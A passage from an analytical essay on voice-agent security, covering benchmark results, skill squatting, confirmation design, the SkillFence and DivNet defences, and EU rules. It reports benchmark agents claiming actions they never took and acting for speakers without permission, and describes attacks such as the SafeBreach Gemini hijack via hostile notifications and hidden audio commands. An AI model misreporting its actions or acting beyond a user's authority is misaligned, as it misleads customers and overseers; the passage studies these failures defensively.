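Most other tests of voice agents don't separate failures caused by mishearing from those caused by poor reasoning or missing permission checks. In Jain, Shukla and colleagues' *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), for example, the best pairing of a speech recogniser and a language model averaged only 60.6% accuracy in filling in the details a tool needs, even in English. That average doesn't show how many of the errors began with a misheard word.

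*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents as customer service representatives for a fictional bank. The agents could look up customers, freeze, cancel or activate their cards, and order replacements. Simulated callers took each agent through 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 calls. Each agent completed between 43.0% and 71.0% of its calls correctly.

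Some of the worst results had no obvious connection with mishearing. The bank's rules required an agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled 1 call in 33 correctly. Agents were also supposed to reveal nothing to a caller who failed the identity check. When callers tried to find out which of their details was wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly. An impostor who learned which detail was wrong could use that to guess the right answer.

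Misrecognition makes that problem harder to fix because a real customer whose surname the recogniser gets wrong will fail the same check as an impostor. If the bank tells its agent to help customers who fail the check, the agent will also help impostors.

At least 27 of the 1,290 criteria that agents failed involved a difference between what an agent told the caller and what it did. In 14 of these cases, the log contained no evidence for the agent's claim. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered another, but it had only placed the order. The 27 cases are just 2.1% of the failures, though Meyer and colleagues counted conservatively. They undermine the idea that users will notice errors in time, because a caller who hears that a card is frozen has no reason to check.

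The figures have some weaknesses. One language model judged every call, with no human judgements for comparison, and the researchers' company runs the platform they tested on. Language models may also be too generous about calls with recognition errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had people and two language models score the same 242 conversations. The human scores for whether the customer's goal was achieved despite recognition errors were 12% to 27% of the language models' scores for telecom calls, and 38% to 66% for retail calls. The human judges disagreed with each other more about this measure than about any other, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Tau-Elicitation* avoids the problem by using a program to compare the saved value with the right one.

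*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different risk, that an agent shared by several people will act for someone who lacks permission. The simulated users included families planning a journey and diners splitting a bill, and each person was allowed to do only certain things. Across the four agents that could use software tools, between 21.81% and 71.81% of sessions with tools contained at least one action that conflicted with the speaker's wishes or authority.

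In one session, Cameron, who had no access to a restaurant reservation, asked how many people it was for. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live looked up the answer under the identity of another diner, Avery, and told Cameron. It also refused to let a third diner, Blake, split the bill by item, which Blake had permission to do. The agent seems to have confused people and permissions rather than misheard words. A perfect transcript wouldn't have prevented this, because the software accepted whatever identity the agent gave it.

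Sessions like this can look successful. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 65.4% of the sessions with tools, but only 52.5% without taking any unauthorized action. For ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0, the corresponding rates were 50.0% and 26.0%. Lin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that voice agents often exceed a user's authority, but very little evidence about misrecognition.

### One misheard payee under three designs

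Suppose a customer who has saved both Joan and John as payees says "send fifteen dollars to Joan", and the recogniser writes "John". The two names differ only in the vowel (JH OW N and JH AA N).

If the agent can only read the account, it can't send anything. It might read out the customer's last few payments to John, which could be embarrassing if other people are in the room, but the customer would probably just ask again.

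If the agent has to confirm payments first, it asks, "Send fifteen dollars to John?" A customer who expects to hear "Joan" may well miss the difference. A customer who notices can say, "No, Joan", but the recogniser may transcribe the name as "John" again. The customer can still give up and pay some other way. The most likely result is a wasted minute, with some risk that the money goes to John.

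If the agent acts at once, John gets the money. The customer may find out from the agent's reply or a bank statement, and then has to ask John to return the money, which may be easy because the customer knows him.

In all of these designs, the agent pays only people the customer has saved, so a stranger cannot profit. Now suppose the agent can pay any business in a public directory, and a thief has registered John's Bakery to collect payments meant for Joan's Bakery. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that customers ask the agent to make 100,000 payments of $20 to Joan's Bakery each month. The recogniser transcribes the name as "John's Bakery" in 1% of these requests, and four in five of the affected customers notice the mistake when the agent asks them to confirm the name.

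| Design | Payments to the thief each month | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0 | $0 |
| Confirm first | 200 | $4,000 |
| Act at once | 1,000 | $20,000 |

The recogniser makes the same 1,000 errors in all three designs. Confirmation reduces the thief's income by 80%, but the remaining $4,000 a month could still make registering one name worthwhile. Removing the thief's listing would reduce that income to zero, even if the agent acted without confirmation.

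### Is the recogniser to blame?

The bakery example supports the view that the recogniser is blameless. A developer who lets software move money based on an unverified guess has made a design error, much like a bank that pays cheques without looking at the signature. The dollhouse orders and the results from *μ-Bench* also support this view. In those cases the software could act without proper authority even when the transcript was correct, so a better recogniser would have changed little.

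Developers who build on a speech recogniser can't always protect against its errors. Kumar and colleagues found that if a skill called "Am X" existed, Alexa would open it every time instead of American Express's own skill, "Amex". A more secure login wouldn't help American Express, because the request would never reach its skill. Kumar and colleagues describe the weakness that skill squatting exploits as "intrinsic to the speech-recognition service itself".

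The view also assumes that the surrounding software has a reliable way to check the transcript. The Echo in Oregon asked for confirmation but misheard the reply. In *Tau-Elicitation*, customers would spell out any value on request, but the agents still saved many wrong values. The same tasks caused no errors in text, so listening probably contributed to the failures.

One response to these errors is to keep voice agents away from important actions, or to confirm those actions on a screen. This is reasonable for a bank, which can choose how its customers approve payments. It works less well for people who can't see a screen or use a keyboard, because a voice agent may be their only practical way to pay.

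Many newer agents don't have a separate speech recogniser. GPT-Realtime-2, for example, takes in audio and calls tools itself, so one company is responsible for both interpreting speech and choosing the action. The developer who connects the model to a bank decides what it is allowed to do.

The most sensible way to divide responsibility is by who could have prevented the harm. For the misheard payee, that is mainly the agent's developer, who knows that money is at stake and can decide what to check before sending it. For "Am X", it was Amazon, which ran both the recogniser and the store. The recogniser's developer is mainly responsible for errors that affect one group of speakers, because it can test for them if it has recordings from many speakers. A bank that receives only transcripts can't tell that "Joan" becomes "John" mostly for customers from one region.

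## How such errors are reported and repaired

A company usually learns about an ordinary recognition error from complaints or its own tests, and treats it as another problem that better training data might fix. A vulnerability goes to a different team, and the person who found it explains privately how an attacker could use it. The details normally become public after the company has had time to respond. Kumar and colleagues reported skill squatting to Amazon this way.

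The two teams also have different aims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank's customers make 100,000 spoken requests a month and the recogniser gets the bank's name wrong in 5,000 of them. Of these errors, 4,000 are scattered across hundreds of wrong names, and the other 1,000 all produce the same name, which a thief has registered. If the quality team halves the scattered errors, the error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the thief still receives 1,000 requests. The security team can stop the thief from receiving those requests by removing the thief's listing, but the error rate stays at 5%.

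Looking for the worst predictable error doesn't take long. Kumar and colleagues finished their test of Alexa in a day, even though they limited themselves to 400 requests a minute to avoid overloading Amazon's servers. A company could run such a test on its own recogniser before releasing each new version.

### Refusing names that sound alike

An attacker gains much less from a predictable error if the skill store rejects the name that the error produces. Amazon's guidelines prohibited skill names that sounded too much like existing ones, but Hooda and colleagues got one approved anyway. Their skill, PhitBit, imitated the skill of Fitbit, the fitness tracker company. Amazon stopped them from copying Fitbit's graphics but let them list Fitbit's login address, privacy policy and website as their own.

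Amazon's reviewers told Hooda and colleagues that one version of their PhitBit skill didn't work, because asking for it had opened the real Fitbit skill. After a later submission, the same request opened PhitBit. The researchers never released PhitBit to the public, and they reported the weakness through Amazon's vulnerability research programme.

A program could check names more consistently, but somebody would have to decide how similar is too similar. Hooda and colleagues calculated a phonetic distance between every pair of names among 51,964 skills. In their tests, Alexa never confused two names more than 400 units apart, so 400 looks like a safe limit. However, about 5% of all pairs are closer than that, which means that an average skill has roughly 2,600 neighbours:

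0.05 × 51,964 ≈ 2,600

A store that enforced this limit would have to refuse almost every new name. The squatting examples from earlier research were all within 250 units, so a lower limit would catch the known attacks but miss some others.

These checks also favour whoever registers first. Google refused names too close to existing ones, so when outsiders took names that overlapped with those of businesses such as Lyft and Papa John's, the businesses couldn't register their own. A squatter could demand money for such a name, so the store would need people to settle disputes. Many overlaps are innocent, because several developers may offer skills for the same task.

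### How SkillFence chooses the right skill

SkillFence, Hooda and colleagues' defence based on a user's web and phone activity, works in four steps:

1. A server reads the web addresses that each skill's developer has listed and searches those sites for a link back to the skill's page in Amazon's store. An impostor can list Fitbit's website but can't make that website link to the impostor's skill.
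2. The server works out which other skills have similar-sounding names.
3. An extension in the user's browser checks which of the linked websites the user visits and which Android apps they have installed. Someone who often visits Fitbit's website probably means Fitbit's own skill.
4. The extension enables that skill in the user's Alexa account and disables its neighbours.

The last step relies on Alexa selecting an enabled skill over a disabled one. Hooda and colleagues tested this on pairs of real skills with similar-sounding names, using both a synthetic voice and requests assembled from recordings of people.

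| Voice and setting | Right skill opened | Wrong skill opened | Nothing opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, normal settings | 62 | 30 | 14 |
| Synthetic, wanted skill enabled and neighbour disabled | 96 | 0 | 10 |
| Recorded, normal settings | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| Recorded, wanted skill enabled and neighbour disabled | 46 | 0 | 2 |

The researchers then collected browsing histories, lists of apps and lists of skills from 116 Alexa users, and requested each user's skills on test accounts. With SkillFence, Alexa opened the correct skill 251 times instead of 194, and the wrong one 6 times instead of 23. In four of those six cases, SkillFence had found no link from the developer's website, and in the other two the user had no matching web or phone activity.

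The defence wrongly disabled 9.17% of the skills that people used, and failed to disable 19.83% of the skills that Alexa might confuse with them.

These results are probably better than an ordinary user would have got in 2022. Of the 162 skills that participants used, 72 had no link on their developers' websites, so the researchers checked and added them by hand. The automatic search found links for only 474 of the 3,659 skills it covered, or 13%.

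Setting up SkillFence took about an hour on average, mostly because the extension worked slowly to avoid Amazon's bot detection. It needs access to the user's browsing history or a list of their apps, though it does the matching on the user's computer. Amazon could avoid most of the delay by letting users enable and disable many skills at once, and could also require developers to link to their skills.

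SkillFence can do little for someone who uses a service only by voice, because that person leaves no web activity to match. It also doesn't address crafted audio, because an attacker whose hidden command names the right skill wants that skill to open.

### Asking before an irreversible action

An agent can ask for confirmation before it does something the user can't undo. This can stop many kinds of error, including a wrong payee, a wrong amount and a command nobody gave. But people who hear many unnecessary questions may start saying "yes" without listening.

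Singh and colleagues at Sprinklr, a customer service software company, scored this trade-off in their telecom and retail conversations. Asking unnecessary questions lowers an agent's confirmation precision, and failing to ask necessary ones lowers its confirmation recall. The table gives the range of scores from three human judges for agents that had no extra information about the customer.

| Type of conversation | Confirmation precision | Confirmation recall |
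|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 0.36–0.39 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Retail | 0.45–0.46 | 0.68–0.74 |

If these scores are shares, more than half of the questions were unnecessary, and the retail agents still missed about three in ten of the questions they should have asked. But two of the telecom recall scores exceed 1, which is impossible for a true share, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Companies can't yet rely on language models to check whether their agents take enough care with irreversible actions. In telecom conversations, human scores for this kind of safety were four to six times as high as those from two language models. Whichever scores are closer to the truth, automatic judging could badly mislead a company.

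An agent that asks only when it is unsure will question some customers far more than others. Suppose it gets a customer's payee wrong with probability p, reads the name back, and lets the customer repeat it until it is right. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed is

1 / (1 − p)

The customer says the name 1.05 times on average with an error rate of 5%, and 2.5 times with an error rate of 60%. The real difference can be larger because errors recur. If a recogniser always turns one customer's "Joan" into "John", repeating the name will never help.

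Asking everyone to confirm every large payment would spread the questions more evenly, but people whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong would still have more trouble answering aloud. A bank could let them press a key instead, or choose from a numbered list of saved payees, since "one" and "two" are much harder to confuse than "Joan" and "John".

### A correct "yes" to the wrong question

Spoken confirmation can fail even if the recogniser gets every word right. In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach described a way to hijack Gemini, Google's assistant, on Android phones by sending hostile notifications through ordinary messaging apps. According to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026), the attack made what the user heard differ from what Gemini's security check processed, so the check could authorise an action the user had never knowingly approved.

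The Hacker News (2026) reported that the possible consequences included opening a victim's internet-connected windows and making the phone join a Zoom call. The attacker didn't need to install anything on the phone.

A recogniser can detect that someone said "yes", but other software must determine what they agreed to. In the Oregon case, the Echo mistook background conversation for an answer. In the Gemini attack, the software could attach a genuine answer to the wrong action. A safer design would store the proposed action in a fixed record, generate the spoken question from that record without a language model, and carry out only the recorded action. This follows Anderson and Needham's advice to state explicitly whatever a message's meaning depends on.

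SafeBreach had previously attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, and Google strengthened its defences in response. Google fixed the newer problem by improving the content classifiers on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. The Hacker News notes that SafeBreach lists no CVE ID for it. A count of voice assistant flaws based on CVE records might therefore miss it.

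### Confirming on another device

An older Digital Trends article on distorted voice commands called confirmation requests a small obstacle, because an attacker could add a distorted "yes". One proposed defence was an audio CAPTCHA, a listening test meant to distinguish people from machines. It would block a prerecorded answer, but many people with hearing or speech impairments would find it difficult, and current speech models might pass it.

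A stronger defence is to have the user approve the action through a second channel, such as a banking app. Audio that triggers the assistant can't also press a button on the user's phone, and the user can more easily tell "John" from "Joan" in writing. The app must show the exact action the assistant is about to take, or the user could again approve one thing and authorise another. If the assistant runs on the same phone as the app, an attacker who controls the phone may be able to tamper with both.

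EU payment rules already require something similar for many online payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code works only for that amount and payee. But banks may make exceptions for payments of up to €30 and for payees the customer has marked as trusted. A €15 payment to John, if he is a trusted payee, could qualify under either exception, so the rules don't necessarily protect a customer who meant to pay Joan.

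A second channel slows down every protected action and requires the user to have another device within reach. This makes a voice agent much less useful to someone who is driving or can't use their hands. A company could reserve the second channel for new payees and large amounts, and set a low spending limit on everything else.

### Testing each group for its worst error

Tay and colleagues built their benchmark to separate the effects of noise, speaker group and language, and found that the performance of all seven recognisers degraded unevenly. A security test has to go further and check whether an outsider could register each group's most common wrong word, or whether that word would trigger a sensitive action. This requires more speakers than a test of average accuracy. Suppose one in ten people in a group has a way of speaking that reliably triggers a dangerous error. The probability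 that a test with ten people includes none of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With 30 people the probability falls to about 4%. Testing 20 groups would then require 600 speakers, each reading every important name and command, and the company would have to recruit more as it added languages. It would also have to collect sensitive information about people's ethnicity or disabilities.

Against a backdoor aimed at one person, retraining on clean recordings, which worked well on Whisper, is a better defence than any such test.

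### Giving each device a slightly different model

Crafted audio is more dangerous when millions of devices use the same recogniser, because one recording may fool them all. Ying Meng and Qiang Zeng of George Mason University presented a defence called DivNet at the ACM MobiSys conference in 2026. It gives each device a slightly different version of the model.

Spider's Web's *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona*, an article in Polish, describes DivNet, which searches for weights in the model that can be changed to make an attack much harder with little effect on how well the model understands ordinary speech. After this analysis, DivNet can produce a new version of the model in a few milliseconds without further training, and the new version recognises speech as fast as the original. The number of possible versions exceeds the estimated number of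 atoms in the observable universe.

The researchers tested DivNet on Wav2Vec2 and DeepSpeech, using audio files and sounds played in a real environment. DivNet substantially reduced the success of attacks prepared for the original model. In one demonstration, the original model recognised a hidden command to unlock a door, but two altered versions did not.

Although there are a huge number of versions, many may respond to an attack in the same way, so a better measure is how many a single recording can fool. If it fooled one in 100 (an invented figure), a burglar outside one house would usually fail, but a broadcast that reached a million devices would still succeed on 10,000. An attacker might also design a sound to fool many versions at once.

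DivNet would probably do little about skill squatting. Its versions are supposed to transcribe ordinary speech as the original does, so they would tend to make the same ordinary errors, including "Rap" for "Rip". It is also most useful where each device has its own recogniser, and doesn't help if the company runs one model on its servers for everyone.

The extra computation is small, but maintenance could become harder. An engineer who receives a complaint would need to know which version the customer had, and the results of testing one version for errors that affect a particular accent might not apply to the others. Meng and Zeng are preparing patent applications and considering commercial use, but no widely used device includes DivNet as standard.

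### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that evaluates job candidates or sorts emergency calls. A home assistant or an ordinary payment agent usually doesn't count as high-risk.

The article treats errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. Paragraph 5 requires the systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples of such attacks include tampering with training data or pretrained models, and inputs designed to make a model fail.

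Crafted audio and backdoors clearly fall under paragraph 5, and an accidental misrecognition falls under paragraph 4. Skill squatting is harder to classify because the user's speech is an ordinary input, not one designed to cause an error, but an outsider still exploits the error. Paragraph 5 also mentions "model flaws", which could cover skill squatting, and the Act doesn't define "vulnerability". A developer would be wise to assume that a predictable error falls under both paragraphs.

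Developers must also state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups. This information could reveal unequal error rates, but the Act doesn't specifically require developers to publish each group's most common wrong word.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

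Developers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents, whether or not anyone attacked the system. If software that sorts emergency calls mistranscribed a caller's words and the caller died as a result, the developer would have to report the incident within 10 days of learning about it. A predictable error that had not yet harmed anyone wouldn't count as a serious incident.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

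The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) is more relevant to home voice assistants. It covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, and its list of important products includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". The manufacturer's own remote processing counts as part of the product if the product needs it to work, so a recogniser on Amazon's servers would normally be covered along with the smart speaker. A voice agent that customers can reach only by phoning their bank probably wouldn't be, although other EU rules cover banks' computer systems.

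The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A wrong name that an outsider can predict and register seems to fit. EU law counts events as well as deliberate acts as cyber threats, so the Act's definition might also include some errors that only an accident would trigger.

The reporting duty is much narrower. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. The duty also covers products sold before the Act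 took effect. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to report a misrecognition merely because it is predictable. The table applies the rules to four cases.

| Case | Would the manufacturer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers show that a misheard name opens the wrong skill | No, though it could do so voluntarily |
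| A thief collects passwords through that skill, and the manufacturer has reliable evidence | Yes, probably as an actively exploited vulnerability |
| A dishonest employee puts a backdoor in a recogniser before its release | Yes, probably as a severe incident |
| A speaker accidentally sends a private conversation to a contact | Probably not |

The last case is debatable. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents, including those that affect a product's ability to keep important data confidential. But its preamble describes these as incidents that affect how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its products, and the Echo's errors in Oregon involved none of these activities. The EU's data protection law fits better, because its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure.

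Even when a thief exploits a misheard name, the duty to report may never arise, because the manufacturer's logs may record only that a customer opened a skill.

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have wider duties that apply even when no victim has been found. They will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, and generally won't be allowed to sell products with known exploitable ones. A vulnerability is exploitable only if an adversary can use it effectively under practical conditions. A list of words that a recogniser gets wrong wouldn't establish that by itself, but a trial in a public store, like the one with sleep sounds, would come much closer.
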